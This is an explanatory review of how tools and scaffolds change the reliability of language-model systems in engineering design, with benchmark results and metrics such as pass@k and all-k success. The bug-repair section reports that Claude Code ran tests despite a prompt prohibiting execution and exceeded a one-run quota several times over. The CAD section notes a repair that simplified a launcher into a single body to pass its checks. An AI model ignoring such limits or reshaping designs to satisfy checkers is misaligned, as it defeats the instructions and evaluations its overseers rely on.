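# Tools and scaffolds around language models in engineering design: their effect on reliability and how to measure it

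## Models, tools and scaffolds, and what a reliability score counts

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Because computer code is text, the model can write many of the files engineers work with, including circuit descriptions, scripts that build a solid in computer-aided design (CAD) software, and input files for structural or flow simulations. An answer is one-shot if the model produces it in a single attempt without any tool output. Such an answer may look right but fail to compile, or compile but describe a part that breaks under load. Engineers therefore usually put the model inside a program that runs what the model has written, returns the result to it, and prompts it for a correction.

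It is hard to measure how much tools and scaffolds increase the share of correct designs. "Correct" can mean several things, and a single score depends on the model, the program around it and the number of attempts.

### One design through the loop

*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 engineering briefs with numerical requirements. One brief is for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle, made from tube of 25.4 mm outside diameter. Stress in the tubes may not exceed 246.7 MPa under four load cases, the point where the driver's helmet sits may move at most 25 mm, and the frame must carry at least 1.5 times the rollover load before it buckles.

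The model receives the brief and a description of the files it must submit. It writes a Python program using CadQuery, a library for building solids from code. The program produces a STEP file, the standard exchange format for CAD. The model also labels the regions where loads and supports act. Before submitting, it can get pictures of the part from 21 angles, some of them x-ray views.

After submission, a separate controller program divides the solid into small elements, applies the load cases and runs CalculiX, an open-source finite-element solver that computes stresses, displacements and buckling loads. The controller compares the results with the limits and writes a short report listing the failed requirements, the measured margins and any problems with the load regions. If the frame buckles at 1.1 times the rollover load, for example, the model receives that figure as text, changes the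 CadQuery program (perhaps by adding a brace) and submits again, for up to ten attempts. In one successful repair of this kind, on a column, the model added bracing and stiffer sections to recover the missing axial capacity.

Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, ran a loop with the same structure on a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel. The model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fills in short files that specify up to about 1,650 values of a CAD model, rather than writing geometry code. A fixed pipeline builds, meshes and simulates each design, and each simulation takes about two hours. The pipeline returns tables of strain that use the same feature names as the design files, so a peak in the table points to the values that could lower it. Checking whether a file builds doesn't count against the limit of 15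 simulations. The session stops when the model reaches that limit or ends the session itself.

The *model* in both cases is the trained language model by itself. A *tool* is a program that the model can call or whose output it receives, such as CalculiX or the CAD library. The *scaffold* is the program around the model. It supplies the prompt and the tools, selects which part of a solver's output to pass on, handles errors and limits the number of attempts. Son and colleagues use two layers of scaffold, because their controller works together with Codex or Claude Code, the coding products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Model, scaffold and settings together make up a *system*. A tool covers only a small part of the scaffold's work, which *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides into six parts: what the model observes, what enters its context (the text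 it receives at each call), how the loop advances, which actions the model can take, what the system stores, and how it checks and repairs.

Many papers call the scaffold a "harness", which causes confusion because a *test harness* is code that runs a design against prescribed tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both senses: an "agent harness (or scaffold)" lets a model act, and an "evaluation harness" runs the tasks and grades the outputs. Son and colleagues use the word in one paper for both the coding products that hold the model and the CalculiX checks that grade the result. A sentence such as "we improved the harness" could therefore mean that the system got better or that the tests changed.

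### Four levels of success

An engineering result can succeed at four levels: the system delivers a file, the file compiles or runs, the design meets its requirements, and the design still meets them under other operating conditions. Each level is harder to reach than the one before, and a published success rate may refer to any of them.

*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the levels separately on 101 tasks in Simulink, a block-diagram environment for simulating dynamic systems. A delivered file must first load, compile and simulate. To qualify, it must also contain the required functions, connect the required signal paths and produce valid output in the test scenarios. Only qualified designs earn points for accuracy, dynamic response, robustness and three other qualities. The last column below is therefore an average score out of 100, not a pass rate, and every unqualified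 design counts as zero.

| System | File delivered | Executes | Qualifies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 94.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 98.7% | 94.7% | 75.6% | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 97.0% | 88.1% | 61.4% | 28.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code | 96.0% | 48.2% | 13.2% | 5.0 |

Counting delivered files would rank GLM-5.3-Flash above Claude Opus 4.8, although GLM's final score is less than an eighth of Claude's. Passing the gates doesn't guarantee a good score either. One radar model passed all three and was organised like a working radar, but its estimates of range and velocity were defective, and it scored zero.

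The fourth level needs a set of scenarios. For an electric axle drive, Zhang and colleagues simulate a nominal start and braking sequence, then weaker acceleration, weaker braking, a cyclic load and an uneven combination of the two pedals. They measure how much of the nominal performance remains. Any such set is finite, so a pass applies only to the scenarios tested. Wang (2026) states this limit explicitly in *Beyond Executable Models* for a benchmark in Modelica, a language that describes physical systems with equations.

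The same benchmark uses "pass" for two different standards. In its 132 repair tasks, the repaired model must keep its interface, pass Modelica's checks and simulate. In the 50 generation tasks, the simulated behaviour must also be correct. Claude Sonnet 5 in Wang's own scaffold, Pufibara, passed 131 of the repair tasks and 32 of the generation tasks. Writing a model from a brief is presumably harder than repairing one, so the difference in standards may not explain the whole gap. The headline total of 202 out of 232 also includes the parameter-tuning tasks, and it combines repairs that only had to run with generated models that also had to behave correctly.

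Evaluating a design in a different simulation can also test whether a result holds up. Starostina and colleagues optimised their stent on a reduced model that covers only the expansion. In that model, one design had 25% lower strain than the original. In an independent, more detailed model that added crimping and material damage, the improvement held up but was smaller, at 14%.

Scores that give partial credit need the same care. In Son and colleagues' longest run, the designs met 60.5% of their requirements on average, but only 9 of 50 (18%) met all of them. The average is useful for tracking progress, particularly when almost no designs pass outright, but the share that meets every requirement is more relevant to someone who has to build the frame.

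### One success in k attempts, or k successes in k

Language models usually sample their output with some randomness, so the same system can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Suppose a system makes n independent attempts at a task and c of them are correct. Two quantities then describe what happens to somebody who takes k of those attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

all-k success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

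C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the first formula, C(n−c, k) counts the choices that contain only wrong attempts, so the fraction is the chance of drawing only wrong attempts, and pass@k is the chance of drawing at least one correct one. The second formula gives the chance of drawing only correct attempts. A benchmark score is the average of either figure over all tasks. At k = 1 both formulas reduce to c/n, the ordinary success rate.

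If a system makes ten attempts and three are correct, the attempts form 45 possible pairs: 21 with two failures, 21 with one success and 3 with two successes. The same system therefore scores 24/45, or 0.53, on pass@2 and 3/45, or 0.07, on all-2 success.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced this estimator for pass@k, using 200 attempts per task. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.51 in the example and is too low on average. They also pointed out that pass@k assumes an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best of the k attempts. One of their models solved 37.7% of a set of small programming problems with a single attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of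 the gain from extra attempts depended on being able to recognise a correct one.

An engineer who can check results is roughly in the oracle's position. If a trustworthy simulation settles whether a bracket holds, she can generate two brackets, simulate both and keep one that holds, which gives her a 0.53 chance of success. Without such a check, she has to accept whatever the system produces, and her chance of success for a single use is pass@1, here 0.30. If she relies on the system repeatedly and every answer has to be right, the relevant figure is all-k success, which is only 0.07 for two uses.

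Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed the all-k measure for this second situation in *τ-bench*, under the easily misread name pass^k. They tested customer service, where no one generates eight replies and keeps the best. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single trial, but only about 25% on all eight trials. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the all-8 figure would have been about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power). The system must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others seldom.

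An average success rate doesn't show whether a system succeeds on the same tasks every time. Suppose one system always solves the same three tasks out of ten, and another solves each of the ten with probability 0.3. Both average 30%. For the first, the average chance of at least one success in two attempts (pass@2) and of two successes (all-2) are both 0.30, and an engineer can learn which tasks to give it. For the second, they are 0.51 and 0.09. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task. This equals 1 when the outcome is always the same and 0 when success and failure are equally likely. They treat consistency as one dimension of reliability, alongside robustness to changed conditions, and found across 15 models that recent gains in capability had brought only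 small gains in reliability.

The k in these formulas counts independent attempts. In a repair loop, the system bases each new design on a report about the previous one, so all the designs belong to one attempt, even if the system runs the solver ten times. A success rate after ten rounds of feedback is therefore not a pass@10 score.

### Errors over many steps

Within one attempt at a long task, errors can occur at many steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.95 and all of them must succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. At 0.99 per step the result is 0.82, and at 0.70 it is below one in a thousand.

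Error rates of this size do occur. *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) describes a system that runs materials simulations by writing Python code. Without access to the source code of the software libraries it uses, the models tested got between 5% and 30% of questions about those libraries wrong, depending on the category. A single wrong function name can make a step fail.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that nothing later repairs an earlier mistake. Tools can make the second assumption false. Suppose a check after each step catches every error and allows one more try with the same 0.95 chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9975, and the 20-step task with probability 0.95. If the check catches only half of the errors, the task succeeds with probability 0.59. That is still far better than the 0.36 without checks, but much of the benefit depends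 on how often the check misses an error.

### Whose score it is

All of these figures describe a system, because changing the scaffold changes the messages the model receives, the number of tries it gets and the point at which it stops. Yet the results are usually published under the model's name, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticize at length in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

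Even careful work can attribute a system's score to the model alone. The SimuVerity paper states that its unit of evaluation is "the agent system (model + harness)", and its main table names both parts. But the accompanying text and several appendix tables list the six scores by model alone. Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 1.13 points, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. Even a larger lead would not have shown which model was better, because the two ran in different harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

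On 38 hard generation tasks in Wang's Modelica benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 submitted 21 Modelica models that simulated properly but behaved wrongly when it ran in Claude Code, and four when it ran in Pufibara. Wang designed Pufibara and ran each task only once per scaffold, so the exact gap deserves some caution. Comparing two whole scaffolds also cannot show which feature caused the difference. Still, the language model was the same in both, so neither count measures Claude Sonnet 5 alone.

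## Compilers and program execution

The simplest check on a model's code is to compile it or run it. A compiler translates source code into something a machine or simulator can execute, and it stops with an error message when the code breaks the rules of the language. An interpreter, such as Python's, executes the code directly, which means many mistakes appear only when the faulty line runs. Both checks are usually quick. They do not require anyone to specify what the design should do, so they cannot show whether it works as intended.

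### From error message to next prompt

A compiler error message normally gives the location of the error and describes the broken rule. *AutoChip* (Thakur, Blocklove and colleagues, 2023) shows one from a model's attempt to write a serial receiver, a circuit that assembles bytes from bits arriving one at a time, in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. According to the message, line 54 assigned a value to the signal `done`, which line 6 had declared as a wire. A wire can't store a value from a clocked block, but a `reg` can. After the model changed the declaration, the circuit compiled but failed 11 tests, and the model had to revise the circuit's logic before all of them passed.

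A crashed Python program returns a traceback, which lists the function calls that led to the failure, with file names, line numbers and an error type such as `TypeError`. A program that runs to the end returns its output and an exit code of zero, even if the output is nonsense.

The scaffold pastes this text into the next prompt. In AutoChip's "succinct" mode, the prompt contains the standing instructions, the task, the latest version of the circuit and the messages about that version. A "full context" mode also keeps every earlier version and its messages. After ten rounds, Claude 2 solved 47.5% of the exercises in succinct mode and 42.1% in full-context mode. GPT-3.5 also did better in succinct mode, by a smaller margin. Including the old errors did not help and may have distracted the models.

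| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A missing semicolon | Compiler or interpreter, before anything runs |
| Names and types | A value assigned to a Verilog wire in a clocked block | Compiler; in Python, usually only a run |
| Library use | A function that the installed version lacks | Compiler in C++; in Python, a run that reaches the call |
| Crash or invalid output | An array of the wrong shape | A run, plus a check of the output format |
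| Legal code, wrong behaviour | Bits in the wrong order | Comparison with the intended behaviour |
| Too inaccurate or too slow | A mesh that is too coarse | Measurement against a limit |

How much a compiler helps depends on how many of a model's errors fall in the upper rows. *RTLFixer* (2023), which describes another system for repairing Verilog, reported that about 55% of all errors in model-written Verilog at the time were syntax errors that stop compilation.

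### A circuit that compiles and is wrong

One of AutoChip's exercises has six 5-bit inputs, `a` to `f`. The circuit should join them end to end, append two 1 bits, and split the resulting 32 bits into four 8-bit outputs, `w` to `z`. GPT-3.5's first answer created a two-bit wire called `tmp`, set it to 11, and then continued with this line:

```verilog
assign {w, x, y, z, tmp} = {a, b, c, d, e, f};
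```

Braces join signals, starting with the leftmost. The model put the two extra bits on the left of the equals sign, among the destinations, when they belonged on the right. The left side is therefore 34 bits wide and the right side 30. Verilog allows this and fills the four missing bits with zeros at the left end, so the inputs land in the wrong places. Two statements also drive `tmp`, which is legal for a wire.

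Suppose `e` is 00001 and all the other inputs are zero. Output `z` should consist of the last bit of `e`, the five bits of `f` and the two 1s, which gives 10000011. The circuit produces 00001000. It compiled without an error and failed 25 of 26 tests. A correct version is:

```verilog
assign {w, x, y, z} = {a, b, c, d, e, f, 2'b11};
```

A stricter compiler setting could warn about the unequal widths, but it would not catch a circuit that joined the inputs in reverse order, because every width would match. GPT-3.5 reached a correct version on its fourth revision, with the help of a testbench (the hardware term for a test harness) that listed the inputs, actual outputs and expected outputs of each failed test.

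### AutoChip's gains, and what has changed since

Thakur and colleagues ran this loop on 120 exercises from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog. The scaffold compiled and simulated each answer with Icarus Verilog, an open-source tool, and returned the messages for up to ten rounds. The table shows how the outcomes in succinct mode changed between the first answer and the last round.

| Model | Passes all tests | Compiles but fails tests | Doesn't compile |
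|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 10 rounds | 26.5% → 37.5% | 40.5% → 57.5% | 33.1% → 5.0% |
| Claude 2, 10 rounds | 32.5% → 47.5% | 36.7% → 50.8% | 30.8% → 1.7% |
| GPT-4, 5 rounds | 60.8% → 81.2% | 19.2% → 12.5% | 20.0% → 7.3% |
| CodeLlama, 10 rounds | 35.3% → 36.2% | 20.2% → 20.7% | 44.5% → 43.1% |

For GPT-3.5, compile failures fell by 28 points, but correct designs rose by only 11. The other 17 points went to circuits that now compiled and still behaved wrongly. GPT-4 was the only one of the four to reduce both kinds of failure, and CodeLlama made almost no use of the messages. (The 89.19% in the paper's abstract comes from a mixed system, in which GPT-4 got one final query on exercises that GPT-3.5 had failed.)

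*Automatically Improving LLM-based Verilog Generation using EDA Tool Feedback* (Blocklove, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the scaffold, in which the model writes several candidate circuits per round. The scaffold ranks those that compile by their share of correct output samples, places the others last, and returns messages only about the best candidate. Only GPT-4o consistently did better with feedback than with independent answers when both methods had the same maximum number of answers. It solved 84.0% of 156 problems with feedback and 78.2% without it.

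The source of the tests also matters. An earlier workflow had the model write both the circuit and its testbench. According to the survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025), those testbenches weren't good enough, and AutoChip now requires the user to supply one. All the models in these experiments are far behind current ones, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to what a Verilog system can do today. Compile errors tended to disappear before wrong behaviour did, and that pattern is more durable. It also appears with much stronger models in numerical software.

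### Three attempts at a numerical solver

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) contains 645 problems in partial differential equations, which describe heat flow, elastic deformation and fluid motion. For each problem, the system must write a complete finite-element solver using one of three libraries. The Python library DOLFINx covers all 645 problems, Firedrake (also Python) covers 510, and deal.II (C++) covers 313.

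The solver must pass three checks in order. First, it must run and return a valid set of values on a prescribed grid. Second, its relative error must be below ten times that of a baseline solver prepared for the benchmark, or below 10⁻⁶ if that is larger. The relative error is ‖u − u_ref‖ / ‖u_ref‖, where u is the solver's answer and u_ref is a hidden reference solution. Third, the solver may take at most three times as long as the baseline.

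GPT-5.4 tried each problem once without feedback and, in a second experiment, up to three times with feedback on each failure.

| Library | One attempt | Up to three attempts with feedback | Gain as a share of one-attempt failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOLFINx | 46.0% | 59.8% | 26% |
| Firedrake | 38.0% | 43.7% | 9% |
| deal.II | 19.2% | 26.8% | 9% |

After a failure, the model received the whole task again, the first 2,000 characters of its previous program, and a report on the first gate it failed. For a crash, the report contained the error text and a list of common causes. For an inaccurate answer, it could include the measured error, and for a slow solver, the measured time. The reference solution and the limits stayed hidden.

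GPT-5.4's one-shot answers averaged about 1,800 tokens, or perhaps 7,000 characters, so the excerpt it received often omitted most of the program it had to repair. A longer excerpt might have helped it fix more solvers. However, the feedback also included the error measured against a reference solution, which an engineer working on a new problem doesn't have, so this feedback gave the model more information than running the program would. The experiment had no condition with three attempts and no feedback, so the 13.8-point gain on DOLFINx reflects the combined effect of feedback and extra attempts.

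More of the programs ran successfully in the three-attempt setting. *PDEAgent-Bench* attributes the gains mainly to repaired compilation errors, crashes, output-format mistakes and misused library functions, but doesn't count the repairs by type. Three groups remained difficult: Stokes problems (slow viscous flow), problems in which a flow carries heat or material much faster than diffusion spreads it, and C++ solvers in deal.II. A Stokes solver must represent velocity and pressure with compatible element types, and it must handle cases where the equations determine pressure only up to a constant. A program that gets this wrong can run to the end and return a wrong field, without an error message that points to the faulty line.

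Some solvers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made one attempt at each problem, passed the first gate but still failed. One solved a convection–diffusion problem in about two seconds without an error message, but its relative error was 9.92 × 10⁻⁴, above the limit of 9.02 × 10⁻⁴. An elasticity solver was accurate enough but took 7.53 seconds, over the limit of 4.80 seconds. Across all Firedrake problems, 40.2% of Gemini's solvers ran but were too inaccurate, while 32.4% passed.

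Better knowledge of the libraries would probably not close this gap. When Gemini received a working skeleton containing the library set-up and output code, its pass rates rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Elaborate scaffolds also didn't help when they were not allowed to use execution results. GPT-5.4 passed 46.0% of the DOLFINx problems by itself, 44.7% inside the CodePDE scaffold and 43.6% inside OpenHands.

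### Repairing software without running it

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forbidding code execution lowers performance, as would be expected if execution feedback fixes a quarter of failed solvers. It used the first 100 tasks from each of two subsets, Lite and Verified, of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects such as Django and SymPy. In each task, the system receives a description of the bug and a copy of the project, and must produce a patch that passes the benchmark's tests.

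In public records of 7,745 earlier runs, systems routinely executed code, running tests 8.8 times per task on average. The average ranged from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in the Mini-SWE-agent scaffold to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands.

Lin and colleagues then ran three systems in five execution modes, for a total of 3,000 runs. In the prohibited mode, the prompt told the model not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. The model could still search and read files, edit code and run one-line Python commands. Two quota modes limited it to one or three test runs. A budget-guided mode allowed any number but reminded the model that each had a cost. The unrestricted mode had no such instructions.

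| System | Tasks | Resolved, prohibited | Resolved, unrestricted | Tokens saved by prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% |

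Prohibiting program execution lowered Claude Code's score by 1 to 3 points and cut its running time by about half. Codex saved much less because test output made up little of the text it processed.

Codex obeyed the prohibition almost completely, but Claude Code still attempted about 0.8 test runs per task, and roughly half of those returned a usable result. When the researchers blocked test commands in the tool settings for the Verified tasks, Claude Code resolved 63% of them, against 67% with unrestricted execution. The quotas restricted testing much less. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code attempted more than six per task, so its quota results don't measure the effect of a quota.

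None of the differences between prohibited and unrestricted execution was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that execution has no effect. With 100 tasks per comparison, only Codex on Verified met the study's formal standard for a gap of less than five points. Claude Code did slightly worse without execution in every comparison, so a small real loss seems more likely than none.

The recordings of the runs suggest why the loss was small. On tasks that Claude Code solved in both modes, it edited a correct file 97% of the time with execution and 98% without, so it didn't need to reproduce a bug to find it. More than half of Claude Code's and Codex's runs involved a single edit, with or without execution. When the models tested their patches, they chose the tests themselves. Among tasks that Claude Code failed in both modes and on which it tested its patch, 81% had at least one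 passing test run, compared with 100% for Codex.

Execution could even hurt performance. OpenCode's small model did best with a nominal budget of one run, resolving 14% of tasks on Lite and 17% on Verified. With unrestricted execution, test output filled its limited context, and it delivered a patch on only 50 of the 100 Lite tasks, compared with 74 under the one-run budget. Larger repairs did not clearly benefit from execution either. On the 13 Verified tasks whose official fix changes the code in four or more places, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it. This sample is too small to show that execution hurts on such bugs, but the result does not support the idea that they need it most.

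### When reading the code is enough

The results for numerical solvers and for bug repair conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.4 had a single attempt at a solver and could not revise it, whereas Claude Code without execution could still read the project and revise its patch any number of times. The solver experiment also returned verdicts from the benchmark's own grader, while the repair systems mostly relied on their own tests. Neither study measures the value of execution in general.

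A strong model can predict the result of a run when the code it can see and what it learned in training determine that result. For example, it can find the error in the faulty Verilog line by adding up the widths on each side. Many SWE-bench bugs are probably similar, because the model can read the whole project, the bug report describes the wrong behaviour, and widely used packages like Django appear often in training data. Memory of the published fixes might also contribute, but Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code produced the same patch in both modes on only 24% of tasks, and Codex on 1%. Word-for-word recall therefore can't explain most of the successes, though general familiarity with the projects is harder to rule out.

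Prediction is much less dependable when the result depends on something outside the text, such as the installed version of a library or numerical values. The models that Zhang and Yakobson tested regularly misremembered library functions. To know that the convection–diffusion solver would miss its limit by 10%, a model would more or less have to do the calculation. But it could tell from the text alone that a Stokes solver combines incompatible elements, a mistake that may produce no message when the code runs. For numerical code, reading and running therefore catch partly different errors, and a system that does only one will miss some of them.

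Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also have stronger successors, which can presumably predict more. Even so, the repair study is weak evidence for doing without a compiler. Python has no separate compile step like Verilog's or C++'s, and the savings in the study came from avoiding long test logs and repeated test runs. Compiling a small Verilog module takes little time and returns a few lines of text, so skipping it saves much less.

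## Simulators and geometry engines

A CadQuery program can run without an error message and still produce a bracket that bends too far, weighs twice the weight limit or has a hole in the wrong place. Finding these faults requires software that calculates properties of the design.

A geometry kernel is the part of CAD software that represents solids as exact faces, edges and corners. It can calculate a part's volume, outer dimensions, centre of mass and clearance from neighbouring parts, and check that its surface has no gaps. A simulator solves equations for how a design behaves, such as the stresses in a loaded part or how a vehicle's speed changes during braking. Simulators need more input than kernels, including material data, loads, supports and a choice of which physical effects to model.

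Access to a simulator can reverse a language model's design advice. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o how to grow drug crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. Without a simulator, the model suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 °C to 3 °C per hour. With access to an industrial process simulator, it found that the faster rate gave larger crystals, and it recommended cooling even faster than 5.25 °C per hour. It didn't name a rate that would reach 50 micrometres, and its advice depends on the accuracy of the process model.

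Comparing a design with a known good one is a poor substitute for simulating it. Experts sorted 95 Simulink models from SimuVerity by how closely they resembled the benchmark's own solutions. Seven of the 39 closest matches scored zero, and half of the 24 highest-scoring models differed partly or wholly in structure from those solutions.

### Turning numerical results into text

A solver's raw output is much too long for a prompt. In the stent study by Starostina and colleagues, the mesh has about 37,000 elements, and the solver calculates strain at eight points in each. That makes about 300,000 strain values for a single moment of the expansion.

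For each element, the scaffold keeps the highest of the eight values. It then assigns each element to the nearest of the stent's 60 crowns, which are the bends in its zigzag struts, and averages the values of the five most strained elements in each crown. The 90th percentile of the 60 averages is the score, Q, which the model has to lower.

The model receives all 60 averages as a table, along with the strains in the other features and the margin on each design limit. One row for the original stent gives a strain of 0.1567 for the crown on ring 0 at 90 degrees. Q alone would show that the stent was too strained but not where. The model can also analyse the full strain field with its own Python code.

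Some scaffolds leave part of this work to another language model. In the crystal study, a model that can read images describes the simulator's plots in words. This needs less custom code for each problem, but the model can misread a curve.

The amount of detail in the feedback probably matters too. In the longest run by Son and colleagues, the finite-element report mainly listed pass or fail results until the sixth attempt. After that, it also listed the size of each shortfall and the load case or region involved, and the share of requirements met rose sharply. There was no parallel run without the added detail, so the extra attempts may have caused some of the rise.

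### Operating the simulator in 2025

Early systems had trouble getting a simulator to solve the right problem. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 problems in COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial finite-element package. The model had to write the commands that build the simulation and then export one number, such as a temperature.

The most elaborate system used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 20 first drafts per problem. It then corrected the best ones over 20 steps, using COMSOL's output for each line of code. Once more than 90% of the lines ran, a second model also commented on whether the simulation matched the problem. With this system, 88% of the lines ran, compared with 62% for a single answer from the same model with the same list of valid physics commands.

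The system produced a valid kind of answer for only two of the 15 problems, and only one of those answers was within 10% of the correct value. It returned 20 °C when the correct temperature was 18.3 °C, but 20 °C is COMSOL's default temperature, so the match was probably an accident. The commands that define the physics failed more often than those for geometry, materials or meshing.

Today's models are far stronger, and the newer studies below mostly give the model a fixed simulation set-up or a working interface to the simulator. FEABench is still useful evidence that a high execution rate can mean little.

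### Measurements and pictures of a part

Geometric feedback is easier to obtain than a physical simulation because it needs no loads or material data. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested it on 100 written descriptions of parts, from plain boxes to shaft couplings with bolt holes and a keyway. Claude Sonnet plans the part and writes CadQuery code with the help of retrieved documentation. The geometry kernel then measures the solid. A separate judge, Claude Opus, compares the description with the code, the measurements and three rendered views, and either accepts the part or writes corrections. The scaffold allows up to three repairs of a program that crashes and up to five rounds of geometric correction.

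The baseline was a single call to Claude Sonnet with none of these aids. A third configuration kept everything except the images. The table gives two measures of agreement with hand-written reference parts. Surface distance is the average squared distance between points on one surface and the nearest points on the other, in square millimetres. Overlap is the volume the two solids share, divided by the volume they cover together.

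| Configuration | Programs that run | Median surface distance | Mean surface distance | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 95% | 0.55 | 28.37 | 0.81 |
| Measurements, no images | 99% | 0.48 | 18.19 | 0.96 |
| Measurements and images | 100% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The images did not change the median surface distance, but the mean fell from 18.19 to 0.74. Because the measure squares distances, a few badly wrong parts can dominate the mean. The effect was largest on the 25 most complex parts, where the mean was 49.68 without images and 1.42 with them. Images can reveal misplaced features even when a part has the right volume and outer dimensions.

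The contribution of the measurements is less clear. The full system accepted 88 of the 100 parts without any geometric correction, so any improvement over the single call on those parts must have come from the plan, the documentation, crash repairs or chance. Barkley and colleagues also did not test a configuration with images but no measurements, and they report no repeated runs. Because the means are so sensitive to outliers, a few lucky first drafts could account for part of the difference.

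Both kinds of feedback missed small gaps between the arms and the central hub of a quadcopter frame. The judge accepted the frame on the first round, and the frame's overlap with the reference was 0.985. If the gaps went all the way through, a count of separate solids would have exposed them. The kernel can provide that count, but someone has to think to request it, for example by writing tests for the particular part, as in CADTests.

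### Finite-element feedback for CAD

Son and colleagues first measured the effect of a single round of finite-element feedback. They ran four models at two reasoning settings each, without the rendered views. For each of the 50 briefs, every configuration submitted a design, received the solver report and submitted one revision. None of the 400 first designs met all its requirements, and only one of the 400 revisions did.

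Partial progress was much larger. The average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points, with changes ranging from −1.3 to +30.9 points depending on the model, its setting and the type of part. Averaged over all 50 briefs, GPT-5.5 at its "high" setting went from 16% to 39%, and Claude Opus 4.7 at "xhigh" went from 17% to 30%. The two models ran in different scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code, so the difference in their gains may not be due to the models.

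Results for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" allow a rough comparison between solver feedback and visual feedback. The model met 19% of requirements with neither, 29% when it could inspect 21 rendered views before submitting, and 37% after one round of solver feedback. The solver condition included a second submission, which could have raised the score by itself. The solver feedback was also based on the same requirements as the score.

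In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts. Its average score rose from 38.8% after one round of feedback to 60.5%, and its working time rose from about 10 to 68 minutes per brief. This run also added a written design plan and the rendered views, and Son and colleagues ran it only once.

The nine designs that eventually met every requirement had been repaired in quite different ways:

- The slender steel column mentioned earlier became a braced box column made of four members, and it passed within the weight limit.
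- A spacecraft panel was strong enough but weighed about 70 kg per square metre. The model kept its outline and represented it as a lightweight sandwich panel, at 4.2 kg per square metre.
- A projectile launcher had excessive stresses and could not be meshed reliably. The model replaced the detailed mechanism with a simpler single body.
- Three other designs already had adequate physical behaviour and mainly lacked labels or mass data that the checker needed.

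Only some of these repairs are the kind of structural engineering the column needed. An engineer would also want to know whether the simplified launcher can still launch, which low stress and a clean mesh don't establish.

### Taking simulation away from a Simulink system

SimuVerity, published in October 2026, tested six systems, all of which could simulate their models while they worked but could not see the benchmark's test scenarios. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, still scored 42.86 out of 100, while the benchmark's reference models averaged 96.01.

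A model that passes the three gates (delivery, execution and engineering qualification) receives up to six scores: accuracy, output quality, working physical mechanisms, correct response to control inputs, robustness across operating conditions, and dynamic response. The evaluator combines them as a weighted geometric mean:

H = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × … × v₆^w₆

The total is a weighted geometric mean of six scores, with weights that add up to 1. A zero on any dimension that counts for the task therefore makes the total zero. One electric axle drive scored 78.25 for its physical mechanisms, 71.88 for its response to control inputs, 99.90 for robustness and 100 on the other three. Accuracy and mechanisms each had a weight of 0.25, control response had 0.20, and the remaining three had 0.10 each, which gave a total of 88.03. The model's excellent torque tracking couldn't fully make up for its weak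 response to braking. The scores agreed closely with the judgement of two experts who rated 30 of the models without seeing the scores (rank correlation 0.94).

Zhang and colleagues then removed tools from the best system. They chose ten tasks it had done well on, one from each engineering field, and ran each three times per condition.

| Tools available | File delivered | Executes | Qualifies | Score |
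|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78.46 |
| No simulation | 53.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 7.88 |
| No MATLAB tool interface | 60.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 18.23 |

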